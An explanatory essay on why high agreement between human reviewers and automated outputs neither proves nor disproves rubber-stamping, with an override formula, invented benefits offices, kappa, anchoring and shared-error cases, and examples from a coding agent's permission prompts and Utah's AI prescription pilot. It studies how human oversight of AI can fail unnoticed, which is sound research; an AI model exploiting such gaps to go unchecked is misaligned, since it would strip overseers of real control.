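# Why high reviewer agreement with automated outputs neither proves nor disproves rubber-stamping

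## What a reviewer's agreement rate records

Many organisations let software work out a decision and then ask an employee to confirm it. In a hypothetical benefits office, for example, a program applies the eligibility rules to each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. A caseworker sees the recommendation on a screen and either accepts it or enters something else, and the claimant gets an answer only after that. Over a year, the caseworkers accept 986 of every 1,000 recommendations, an agreement rate of 98.6%. Numbers of this kind are easy to collect and publish, and people draw large conclusions from them.

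An *automated output* is the score, recommendation, classification or proposed action that a system presents to a person. The *reviewer* is the person who must approve, change or reject that output before it takes effect. The *agreement rate* is the share of reviewed cases in which the final decision matches the automated output, here 98.6%. An *override* is a final decision that differs from the output, so the override rate is 1 minus the agreement rate, or 1.4%.

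The agreement rate sets an upper limit on how many errors the caseworkers corrected. They changed 14 results in every 1,000, so they cannot have corrected more than 14 errors. We cannot tell from the rate whether those changes were corrections or the caseworkers' own mistakes.

### What the log leaves out

The 98.6% agreement rate comes from a log in which each row gives a claim number, the recommendation, the final decision, and perhaps the caseworker's name and the time. The rate is the share of rows in which the recommendation and decision match. The log doesn't record whether the recommendation was right or what the caseworker would have done with a different one.

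The usual complaint about a high agreement rate is that reviewers are *rubber-stamping*, meaning that they would approve an output whether or not it was right. Suppose the program recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, and the claimant does earn too much. One caseworker adds up the payslips and accepts the recommendation. Another accepts it without opening them. Both make the same correct decision and leave identical rows in the log. They differ in what each would have done if the program had misread a payslip. Whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping therefore depends on what they would have done in circumstances that did not arise, and a log of approvals does not record that.

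Over a year the program probably misreads some payslips, so the log probably contains approvals of wrong recommendations. But those rows look like all the others until somebody goes back to the claims and works out the right answers, and the evidence then comes from that rework rather than from the log.

Rubber-stamping also comes in degrees. A caseworker may question a payment ten times the usual size but miss a misapplied savings rule every time, so anyone who alleges rubber-stamping should specify which errors they mean. Attention can also vary across a queue. Employers using software to score job applicants argued that people were meaningfully involved because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants, and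 it described them as "rubber-stamping" those scores or not intervening at all. One agreement rate for the whole applicant pool would combine the candidates managers considered with those they ignored.

Rubber-stamping is also not quite the same as not reading. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents, programs that plan and carry out software tasks largely on their own. One shortcut the developers described was treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. A developer who approves whenever the tests pass may have read none of the code, but would presumably withhold approval when the tests fail, so some kinds of error would still prevent approval. By contrast, a caseworker who reads every file to the end but always trusts the program's recommendation over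 their own judgment would approve a wrong one.

European data protection law raises the same counterfactual question. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives an organisation a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU guidelines meant to close this loophole. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision still counts as solely automated. But a careful reviewer who checks a correct refusal and agrees with it has not influenced that result either, so the test makes sense only if influence includes a readiness to change the result when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful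 oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Judging that improvement also requires a comparison with the decisions the system would have produced alone.

### Two opposite inferences

People who see a very high agreement rate tend to jump one of two ways.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that reviewers have stopped reading if most of what they review is safe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts asking for permission to run commands. It wrote that a rate that high "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively", but granted in the same sentence that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If nearly all the commands are safe, users who studied every one would also approve nearly all of them, so 97% is about what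 one would expect from either careful or reflexive users. Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, but its main support has to come from an experiment in which testers met a planted dangerous command.

Others use the same sort of number to measure the system. In a Utah pilot, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions since January 2026, with some of the state's usual rules waived. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. State officials declined, and in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) they invited the board to look at "AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics to evaluate the system's performance". Concordance here means agreement,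 and the share of outputs that reviewers approved measures the quality of the outputs only if the physicians would have objected to bad ones.

Doctronic had already made a similar argument in its proposal to the state, which is included in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). To show the "accuracy of our model", the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the figure convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely and reliably, and it also impressed the state's Department of Commerce. Its value as evidence depends on whether the clinicians settled on their plans before seeing the AI's. If they did, the two judgements were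 independent and their agreement is real evidence, though both can still be wrong. If the clinicians had the AI's plan in front of them, the 99.2% is an agreement rate like the benefits office's. The rate also depends on what is compared, since the leading diagnoses agreed in only 81% of the same encounters.

The same pilot results give different agreement rates depending on what counts as agreement and which outputs are included. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician then looked at the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as approved when either physician found it appropriate.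 The system passed the other 28% of all cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians thought that step appropriate in 69% of those cases and overcautious in the rest. Combining both kinds of output gives an agreement rate of about 85%.

The 91% agreement rate is mild evidence against wholesale rubber-stamping, because a physician who holds up one recommendation in eleven is evidently looking at something. It is weaker evidence about the cases that physicians passed without comment, and these physicians work with Doctronic. Utah's officials have not relied on the figure alone. In an early status update on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, they asked for more time before anyone drew firm conclusions about performance, and the state has since begun an independent review. Doctronic also rates the medical risk in cases where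 its system and the clinicians disagreed. That is sensible, but it cannot reveal an error that the physician also missed, because such a case counts as an agreement.

A high agreement rate can apparently lead to less human review whether people take it as a sign of inattentive reviewers or of reliable outputs. Anthropic believed that users were clicking through prompts, so it made an automated check the default in place of most of them. Under Utah's agreement, physicians review renewals before issue for the first 250 patients, after issue for the next 1,000, and then only in a monthly sample of 5–10%, with physician concordance as one of the benchmarks along the way.

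### Both can be true

A system can be accurate even if its reviewers have stopped reading, and its accuracy may help make them inattentive. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) gives the example of a fraud detector that is right 98% of the time. Its reviewer has to stay alert through 49 correct predictions to catch one mistake, probably for pay that assumes much easier work. This argument is plausible, though it is based on the nature of the job rather than on measurements of anyone's attention. In the benefits office, then, accurate software and bored caseworkers could both contribute to the 98.6% agreement rate. The rate depends on how often the system errs and how often reviewers notice, so offices that differ widely in both can have the same rate.

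As long as the software's recommendations are right, the decisions are sound, and a careless approval does the claimant no more harm than a careful one. But when approvals are careless, the office pays for checking that it does not get, and it misleads claimants if it assures them that a person looked at their case.

That holds until the system changes or fails. Suppose the government raises the savings limit for a benefit and nobody updates the program. The program then wrongly recommends refusing every claimant whose savings fall between the old and new limits. Attentive caseworkers override these recommendations, so the agreement rate falls and a manager asks why, but inattentive caseworkers let the refusals go out and the rate stays the same. A manager who sees a steady 98.6% therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether nothing has gone wrong or something has gone badly wrong and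 nobody is checking.

An agreement rate from the spring describes only the version of the system in use then, and systems change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that physicians have judged some of its escalations overcautious. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned, in a commentary described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, that once an institution has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to alter it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start. By July the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and no physician would then be there to catch a new fault before a prescription reached the pharmacy. *Utah launches health care AI push with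 new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state announced further clinical pilots in October, this time with outside evaluators.

### Other places to look

The agreement rate cannot establish what reviewers would do with a wrong output, so answering that question requires other evidence. A *procedural test* covers the conditions of review, such as whether the reviewer has the time, information, authority and competence to disagree. An *outcome test* covers results, such as how often decisions change and whether the changes are right. *Counterfactual evidence* is evidence of what the reviewer would have decided had the output been different, wrong or absent.

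Recent guidance tends to mix these. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), which uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only appear to provide control, asks whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. It also considers results, including the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers correct the system, but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight and calls for reviews of individual cases as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping and asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the output, which gives a little evidence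 in every case of what they would have decided without it.

ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including any challenge or override and the reasons for it. It lists "mystery shopping" only as an option to consider. In this test, someone deliberately supplies misleading information to find out whether the human's input is meaningful.

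## Why one rate cannot show both system accuracy and reviewer attention

A short formula relates the agreement rate to the system's error rate and to how often reviewers accept its correct and incorrect outputs. It also shows what else we would need to know to distinguish between offices that all report 98.6% agreement.

### The override formula

Suppose every claim in the benefits office ends in payment or refusal. A recommendation is then either right or wrong, and overriding a wrong one always corrects it. The *system error rate*, e, is the share of automated outputs that are wrong before review. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

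An override can come about in two ways. Sometimes the program is wrong and the caseworker changes the result, which happens in a fraction e·c of all cases. Sometimes the program is right, as it is in a fraction 1 − e of cases, and the caseworker changes the result anyway in a fraction f of those. The override rate, r, is the sum:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·f

The agreement rate is 1 − r. Wrong outputs that the reviewer approves, or *surviving errors*, make up e·(1 − c) of all cases. Each one raises the agreement rate as much as the approval of a correct output does.

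Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) calculate the share of animals that test positive by adding the share that are infected and detected to the share that are healthy and flagged by mistake. If a wrong output corresponds to an infected animal and an override to a positive test, the catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity. Specificity is the share of healthy animals that test negative, so the false override rate corresponds to 1 minus specificity.

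Researchers who study how people use AI advice make the same distinction under other names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice (1 − c) and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice (f). The review excluded studies that measured only things like accuracy or agreement with the AI, and covered 22 papers.

### Three offices at 98.6%

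Three invented offices show how much e, c and f can vary while r stays the same. The counts are averages per 1,000 cases, so some are fractions.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate (e) | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| False override rate (f) | 0.5% | 0.44% | 1.385% |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
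| Correct outputs overridden | 5.0 | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| All overrides | 14.0 | 14.0 | 13.9 |
| Agreement rate | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Surviving errors | 1 | 90 | 0.9 |

Office A has a good program and careful caseworkers. Office B has a bad program, and its caseworkers miss nine errors in ten, so about 90 claimants in every 1,000 get a wrong answer that a caseworker has approved. Office C has an excellent program and caseworkers as inattentive as Office B's. All three have an agreement rate of 98.6%. Someone who takes that rate as a sign of rubber-stamping would be wrong only about Office A, while someone who takes it as a sign of an accurate program would be wrong only about Office B.

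Offices A and C let through almost the same number of errors, but for different reasons, which matter once the programs get worse. Suppose a missed change in the savings limit causes both programs to get 5% of claims wrong. If the caseworkers' habits stay the same, Office A lets through 5 errors per 1,000 claims and its agreement rate falls to 95.0%, which a manager would notice. Office C lets through 45, and its rate falls from 98.6% to 98.2%.

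Office C's figures also show that review can do harm. Its program alone would make one wrong decision per 1,000, but review raises that to nearly 15, because the caseworkers overturn about 14 correct recommendations and hardly ever find the wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight developed from a research seminar, calls for oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

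### One equation, three unknowns

A log of recommendations and decisions gives r but none of the values on the right-hand side of the formula. Lewis and Torgerson note that the epidemiological version of the model has three parameters, while the data give only one piece of information. A longer log doesn't help, because a million rows would let us estimate r very precisely but leave just as many combinations of e, c and f that fit it.

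Any conclusion drawn from the rate therefore depends on an assumption. Laliberté, Joseph and Gold (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling for Estimating the Prevalence*, found this in studies of schizophrenia that relied on Quebec's health insurance records. Those studies counted recorded diagnoses as if the records included every case and contained no false ones. Reading 98.6% agreement as 98.6% accuracy makes the same assumption about caseworkers, that c is 100% and f is zero, because r generally equals e only under those conditions. The accusation of rubber-stamping also assumes something, that the program makes appreciably more errors than the caseworkers override.

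The rate does rule out a few combinations of c and f, because r is a weighted average of the two and must lie between them. If caseworkers are more likely to override a wrong recommendation than a right one, then f is at most 1.4% and c is at least 1.4%. This meaningfully limits f but barely limits c, since even Office B's caseworkers easily exceed that minimum.

Veterinary researchers solve this problem by using data from other studies. Lewis and Torgerson describe a farm where one of 118 cattle tested positive for tuberculosis. Other studies had found that the skin test is positive for about 78% of infected animals and negative for about 99.9% of uninfected ones. Combining those two figures with the single positive result gives an estimated infection rate of about 0.96%.

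Another way to separate system accuracy from reviewer attention is to have several people judge each case. With three reviewers there are seven unknowns (e, plus a catch rate and a false override rate for each person), and the patterns of who overrode which cases give seven independent counts, just enough to solve for them. But this works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Some misapplied rules are hard for everybody to spot, and caseworkers who have seen the same recommendation may all be swayed by it. If three reviewers approved the same wrong refusal for these reasons, their agreement would look like good evidence that the refusal was right.

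Even with good figures for c and f, the override rate is a poor measure of a system when reviewers are inattentive. Solving the formula for e gives (r − f)/(c − f), so a small gap between c and f magnifies any error in the inputs. In a log of 1,000 cases, chance alone typically shifts the override rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which shifts the estimate of e by about 0.4 points in Office A and 4 points in Office B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the same problem where an AI model grades other models' answers, and finds that mistaken figures for the grader's reliability can badly distort the result when the gap is small.

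The formula also treats c as fixed, but reviewers may well adjust their effort to the errors they expect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI model that checked other AI drafts. The instructions said that a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose. The experiment had no human subjects, but people with a full queue face a similar trade-off.

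If reviewers pay less attention when a program improves, agreement can rise while the number of uncaught mistakes barely falls. Suppose an office cuts its program's error rate from 5% to 1%, and its caseworkers, knowing this, go from catching 80% of errors to catching 20%. If they never override a correct output, agreement rises from 96% to 99.8%, but uncaught errors fall only from 10 per 1,000 outputs to 8.

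### What a known error rate adds

It would be going too far to conclude that high agreement can never count against reviewers. It can do so decisively once somebody knows the error rate from another source, such as re-examining a sample of decided cases. Corrected errors can't outnumber overrides, so e·c is at most r, and therefore:

c ≤ r/e

Suppose the program is wrong in 10% of cases and caseworkers override 0.5%. Every 1,000 cases then include 100 wrong outputs and 5 overrides. Even if all 5 overrides corrected errors, the caseworkers caught only 5 of the 100, so their catch rate is at most 5%. We can calculate this limit from the two rates without watching or timing the caseworkers.

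At 98.6% agreement, the strength of the bound depends heavily on the error rate, e. If e is 10%, reviewers caught at most 14% of errors, which is close to Office B's true catch rate of 10%. If e is 2%, the limit rises to 70%, so the review could still be fairly good. If e is 1.4% or lower, the bound doesn't rule out any catch rate, so it could never have been used to expose the caseworkers in Office C.

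An estimate of e from a sample has a margin of error, and anyone accusing reviewers of rubber-stamping should use the low end to be fair. If an auditor re-examines 200 randomly chosen claims and finds 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% range for the error rate is roughly 6% to 15%. With 0.5% overrides, the low end means reviewers caught at most about 8% of the errors instead of 5%, which still counts strongly against them. The sample also has to come from the same queue and period as the override rate. If the error rate was measured before a software update, caseworkers could be blamed for missing errors that the program no longer makes.

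High agreement can support a claim of accuracy when there is separate evidence that the reviewers would have objected to errors. If someone measures the catch rate c, for instance by planting known errors in the queue, then the error rate e is at most r/c, where r is the rate of disagreement. With 98.6% agreement and a catch rate of 90%, the program is wrong in at most about 1.6% of cases, and at most about 1.6 errors per 1,000 cases get past review. With the same agreement but a catch rate of only 10%, the error rate could be as high as 14%.

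A catch rate measured on one kind of case may not hold for another. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy is specific to the population in which researchers measured it, and advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures. Caseworkers who catch nine in ten planted arithmetic errors may still miss most misapplied savings rules.

One more fact would turn either bound into an exact value. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* gives the algebra for medical records, where the remaining quantities can be calculated from the observed rate and two others. In an office, the catch rate could be calculated from the observed agreement rate, the error rate and the share of overrides that were right.

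### Five hundred approvals in a row

The bound uses long-run rates, but people often judge a reviewer on a limited number of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for people who supervise AI that writes, defends and tests software: an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

As a statement about long-run rates, the rule follows from the bound, because if r is zero and e is not, then c must be zero. But a manager sees only a finite number of approvals, and a careful reviewer may override none of them because the machine made no mistakes in that sample.

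Two hypothetical caseworkers have each approved 500 recommendations in a row. One catches 90% of errors and never overrides a correct output. The other never overrides anything, so was certain to approve all 500. If the system's error rate is e, the careful caseworker has a 1 − 0.9e chance of approving any one recommendation. Assuming errors occur independently of one another, the chance of that caseworker approving all 500 is (1 − 0.9e)^500.

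With an error rate of 1%, the careful caseworker approves each recommendation with probability 0.991, so the chance of 500 approvals in a row is 0.991 to the power of 500, or about 0.011. Such a run is about 92 times as likely from the caseworker who never overrides. With an error rate of 0.1%, the careful caseworker's chance of an unbroken run rises to about 0.64, and the run is only about 1.6 times as likely from the caseworker who never overrides.

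The results differ so much because the number of errors to catch differs. At a 1% error rate, a run of 500 outputs contains five errors on average, and a careful reviewer would be very unlikely to miss them all. At 0.1%, the same run contains half an error on average and has a 61% chance of containing none. About 5,000 approvals at that rate would provide evidence as strong as 500 at 1%.

The manager still has to combine these ratios with prior beliefs, using Bayes' rule. Suppose experience suggests that one caseworker in 20 never overrides and the other 19 are careful. After 500 straight approvals, the probability that this caseworker never overrides rises from 5% to about 83% if the error rate is 1%, but only to about 8% if the error rate is 0.1%.

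Ghanem's rule is therefore sound for a machine that errs fairly often but unfair for a very accurate one. A manager who applied it after 500 cases with an error rate of 0.1% would condemn nearly two-thirds of the reviewers who catch nine errors in ten. A better rule would apply only when a reviewer has gone without an override for so long that the machine must have made several errors. Ghanem's list of indicators is more careful than the rule because it compares the override rate with the measured error rate and tracks how many deliberately planted faults the reviewer catches.

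A run of approvals with no overrides is compatible with a low override rate, and the shorter the run, the higher that rate could be. In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model re-judged 40 items and agreed with every verdict. The study notes that this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a disagreement rate of about 7%. By the same arithmetic, 500 approvals without an override are compatible with an override rate of up to 0.6%. If the program errs 1% of the time, the reviewer could then be catching up to 60% of its errors.

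The 92-to-1 figure also depends on using a very good reviewer for comparison. If the comparison is instead with a caseworker who catches only 10% of errors, the ratio at a 1% error rate drops from 92 to about 1.6. The run is therefore strong evidence against excellent review, but it barely helps distinguish a caseworker who catches one error in ten from one who catches none.

The ratio also depends on the assumption that careful caseworkers never override a correct output. If they have a false override rate of 0.5%, as in Office A, the ratio at a 0.1% error rate rises from 1.6 to about 19. Most of that increase arises because such a caseworker would normally have overturned a correct recommendation or two by the end of the run, which has nothing to do with catching errors. A reviewer who avoids overturning correct recommendations deserves no blame for it.

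Errors that come in bursts would weaken the evidence again. A program that applies one outdated rule may be right for months and then wrong about every claim the rule affects, so 500 approvals could easily fall in a period without errors even if the yearly error rate is 1%.

### Overriding without looking

If a lack of overrides can be innocent, a supply of them can be worthless. The formula makes this easier to see in a rearranged form, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses for AI models that grade answers:

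r = f + e·(c − f)

Suppose a caseworker overrides recommendations at random, without opening the files. The caseworker is then equally likely to change right and wrong outputs, so c equals f, the second term is zero, and the override rate is f regardless of the program's accuracy. A caseworker who rejects a random 1.4% of recommendations will agree with 98.6% of them, whether the program is perfect or very inaccurate.

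An organisation that worries about rubber-stamping may start to expect a certain number of overrides, and the easiest way for reviewers to supply them is to pick cases at random. Suppose the program is wrong 10% of the time and a caseworker overrides a random 5% of its recommendations. The agreement rate drops to 95%, which looks healthier. But per 1,000 cases, the caseworker corrects 5 errors and overturns 45 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 140. This is one reason a high correction rate need not mean good oversight, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* cautions.

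Few reviewers are likely to choose at random, but a milder version of the problem is plausible. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they want before acting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with an AI fail to reveal changes in that evidence threshold. A caseworker under pressure to disagree more may lower the threshold, which raises both the catch rate and the false override rate without making the caseworker better at recognising errors.

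*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, from the loss caused by the person's difficulty in telling cases apart. An agreement rate measures reliance in this sense, but rubber-stamping is mostly a problem of not telling cases apart.

### Cohen's kappa

Statisticians have a standard adjustment for agreement rates that look impressive only because one answer is very common. If a program recommends payment for 98% of claims and a caseworker pays 98% of claims without knowing what the program recommended, they will agree most of the time even if their choices are unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected from two unrelated raters who each keep their own overall rates, Pe:

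κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than the baseline. It can be far lower than raw agreement. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compared how failures in two AI companies' product recommendations were classified, found raw agreement of 95.1%. But both sets of results put about 96% of failures in the same category, so the baseline was 93.0% and kappa was only 0.29.

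Kappa cannot remove the uninformative part of a reviewer's agreement rate, because it is calculated only from the recommendations and decisions already in the log. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement between two raters reliability. Kappa applied to a program and its reviewer concerns reliability, and correcting for chance does not show which decisions were right. If Offices A, B and C each recommend payment for half their claims and have equal numbers of overrides in each direction, all three get a kappa of about 0.97, including the one that lets through 90 errors per 1,000.

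Kappa can also change when neither the program nor the caseworkers have. Suppose there are still 14 overrides per 1,000 claims, seven in each direction, but the program now recommends payment for 98% of claims instead of half. Agreement is still 98.6%, but the baseline rises from 50% to about 96%, and kappa falls from 0.97 to 0.64. The fall reflects the mix of claims, so a manager would be wrong to blame the caseworkers for it.

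In the extreme case, where the system always gives the same output, kappa does not depend on the reviewer at all. A coding agent that asks permission to run a command always proposes running it. If users approve 97% of these requests, the agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so kappa is exactly 0 whether users studied every command or none. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports the same effect in an ordinary rating exercise, where two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and kappa was 0.00.

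When nearly all answers fall into one category, researchers sometimes report raw agreement instead of kappa. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had two people check whether AI-written explanations made factually supported claims. The two agreed in 98.3% of cases, nearly always that the claim was supported, and the study reported that percentage because such lopsided answers made kappa uninformative. This was reasonable because the two people labelled the explanations independently and without seeing an AI judge's verdicts, whereas a caseworker who decides with the recommendation on the screen is not judging independently of it.

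That dependence is the more basic reason kappa doesn't fit. Kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, but a reviewer may agree out of deference. Deference produces far more agreement than chance, so it raises kappa just as genuine agreement would.

Choosing a different baseline doesn't solve this. Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, often stays high where kappa falls sharply, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that switching to it changes the underlying model rather than correcting the same estimate. Many of these coefficients share kappa's form, in which complete agreement gives a score of 1 for any baseline below 1, so a caseworker who accepts every recommendation unread would get that score.

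## Other causes of near-total agreement

The three invented offices differ only in how often the program errs and how often caseworkers override it. But caseworkers can miss errors for reasons other than boredom, and some causes of high agreement arise before a case reaches them. The cause matters because a remedy for one may not fix another.

### Anchoring

A caseworker who sees the recommendation before studying a file may reach a different answer than they would have without it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. The first figure or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it, even if they think hard about the case.

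Suppose a benefit stops at an income of £1,000 a month, and a caseworker has to estimate a claimant's irregular earnings. A program estimates £1,100 and recommends refusal. Working alone, the caseworker would have estimated £940 and paid the claim. If seeing the program's figure moves the caseworker's estimate halfway towards it, the estimate becomes £1,020 and the caseworker refuses the claim, having read every payslip and believing that the answer is their own. If their unaided estimate had been £880, it would have moved to £990 and they would have overridden the program. Anchoring therefore prevents overrides in close cases but not in more obvious ones.

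In at least one kind of expert work, it is realistic to expect people to move about halfway toward an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave an AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, whether or not this improved their answer. They apparently relied on it more under time pressure.

If the log includes the amounts, a shortage of overrides near the £1,000 limit is suspicious. A small mistake can change the result in these cases, so caseworkers who judge independently should disagree with the program more often near the limit than elsewhere. Comparing caseworkers' conclusions with and without seeing the program's output gives firmer evidence. Anchoring on the output still improves decisions if the program's estimates are usually closer to the truth than the caseworkers' own.

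An output can also steer a reviewer without containing a number. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes an imaginary university that uses AI to sort students' requests for support. A staff member sees a summary with buttons to approve, edit or refer. By then the system has interpreted the student's message and picked out what it treats as relevant. If it left out the sentence that mattered, the staff member won't find it by reading the summary carefully.

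### Shared error

A reviewer and a system can also agree because both rely on the same wrong information. Suppose an employer reports a claimant's pay twice and the duplicate goes into the office's income file. The program recommends refusal. A caseworker who adds up the same file by hand, without seeing the recommendation, gets the same total and refuses the claim too. A mistaken guidance note has the same effect if the programmers and caseworkers both follow it.

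Office A shows how little this affects the agreement rate. Suppose duplicate pay records make another 2% of its program's recommendations wrong, in addition to the original 1%, and the caseworkers, who use the same records, notice none of the new errors. The agreement rate is still 98.6%, but surviving errors rise from 1 to 21 per 1,000 claims, even though the caseworkers are no less careful than before.

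Two reviewers can have the same blind spots even without a faulty file. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones different AI reviewers found. Across ten systems, the average correlation between two reviewers' detections was 0.39, where zero would mean that their detections coincided only as often as their catch rates imply. If two reviewers caught 80% and 91% of errors and their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 1.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, both would miss it about 6.3% of the time. All the reviewers in the experiment were AI systems, so we can't infer from it how often a caseworker and a benefits program share a blind spot.

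Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found a larger overlap among eight set-ups of a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The set-ups sorted 1,199 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and all eight agreed on about three-quarters of the questions. On 191 of those, about a fifth, their shared answer differed from the human coders' label. Set-ups of one model are an extreme case, and human coders make mistakes too, but anyone who had taken the agreement as confirmation would have accepted the model's labels for all 191 questions.

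In the log, a shared error looks like any other approval, perhaps with a reasonable reading time. A second caseworker who redid the claim from the same file would only repeat the error. To find it, somebody has to check information from outside the file, for example by getting the payslips from the claimant or comparing the guidance note with the law.

### Systems that learn from their reviewers

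Developers who build a program from examples need cases that already have answers, and an office's past decisions are a convenient source. The program learns to predict what the caseworkers would have decided, including their habitual mistakes. Suppose the caseworkers have for years counted a certain student grant as income, although the law exempts it. The program learns to recommend refusing grant holders, and the caseworkers agree and would have refused those claims anyway. High agreement in the first week means that the program imitates the office well, as its developers intended.

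The usual accuracy test has the same weakness. Developers hold back some old decisions and count how many the program reproduces, so an "accuracy" of 98.6% would again mean agreement with the caseworkers. Accuracy in Yorke's experiment also means agreement with human coders, and Yorke cautions that this doesn't establish that the labels are valid for their intended use. Retraining can make the problem worse if the office feeds each approval back to the program as a correct answer, because this adds new examples of the old mistake every month.

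If benefits lawyers working from the statute disagree with the program far more often than the office's own caseworkers, who supplied the training decisions, the program has probably learned a local habit. A change in the law can also be informative, because caseworkers who know the new rule should start to disagree with a program that still reproduces the old decisions.

### Unequal cost of disagreement

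A caseworker may notice a probable error and approve it anyway because disagreeing is too much trouble. If an approval takes one click and an override takes a written reason and a supervisor's signature, a caseworker with a long queue tends to override only when sure. The University of Kent post makes the same point about software that requires one click for an approval but several steps for a rejection.

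Suppose a caseworker would change 30 of every 1,000 recommendations if changing one were as easy as approving it. If each change requires a 20-minute form, the caseworker changes only the 14 that look worst. Agreement rises from 97.0% to 98.6%, although the caseworker has the same doubts as before. The effect on claimants depends on whether the other 16 recommendations were wrong. If most were, the form has left real errors uncorrected, but if most were right, it has prevented bad overrides. Such a form might therefore help in Office C, where nearly all overrides are mistakes.

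Written reasons also help anyone who later has to judge whether an override was right. An office that wants this record without encouraging reviewers to approve could ask for a short reason both for overrides and for a random sample of approvals.

It can be difficult to tell from outside whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation is harder for the reviewer. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies written rules to immigration records and recommends what action staff might consider next. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. According to ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom-of-information request, the department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting and encourages staff to reject an action they consider inappropriate. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the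 main casework system to set it in motion.

On that account, accepting may create more work than rejecting, which would tend to discourage careless approval. Whether accepting is more work depends on what rejecting involves and whether staff would have had to make the later entry anyway. The regulator accepted the department's account when deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents, but it did not test how carefully staff review recommendations. Having no targets removes one pressure to agree. Encouragement to reject is weaker evidence, since a busy team may not act on it.

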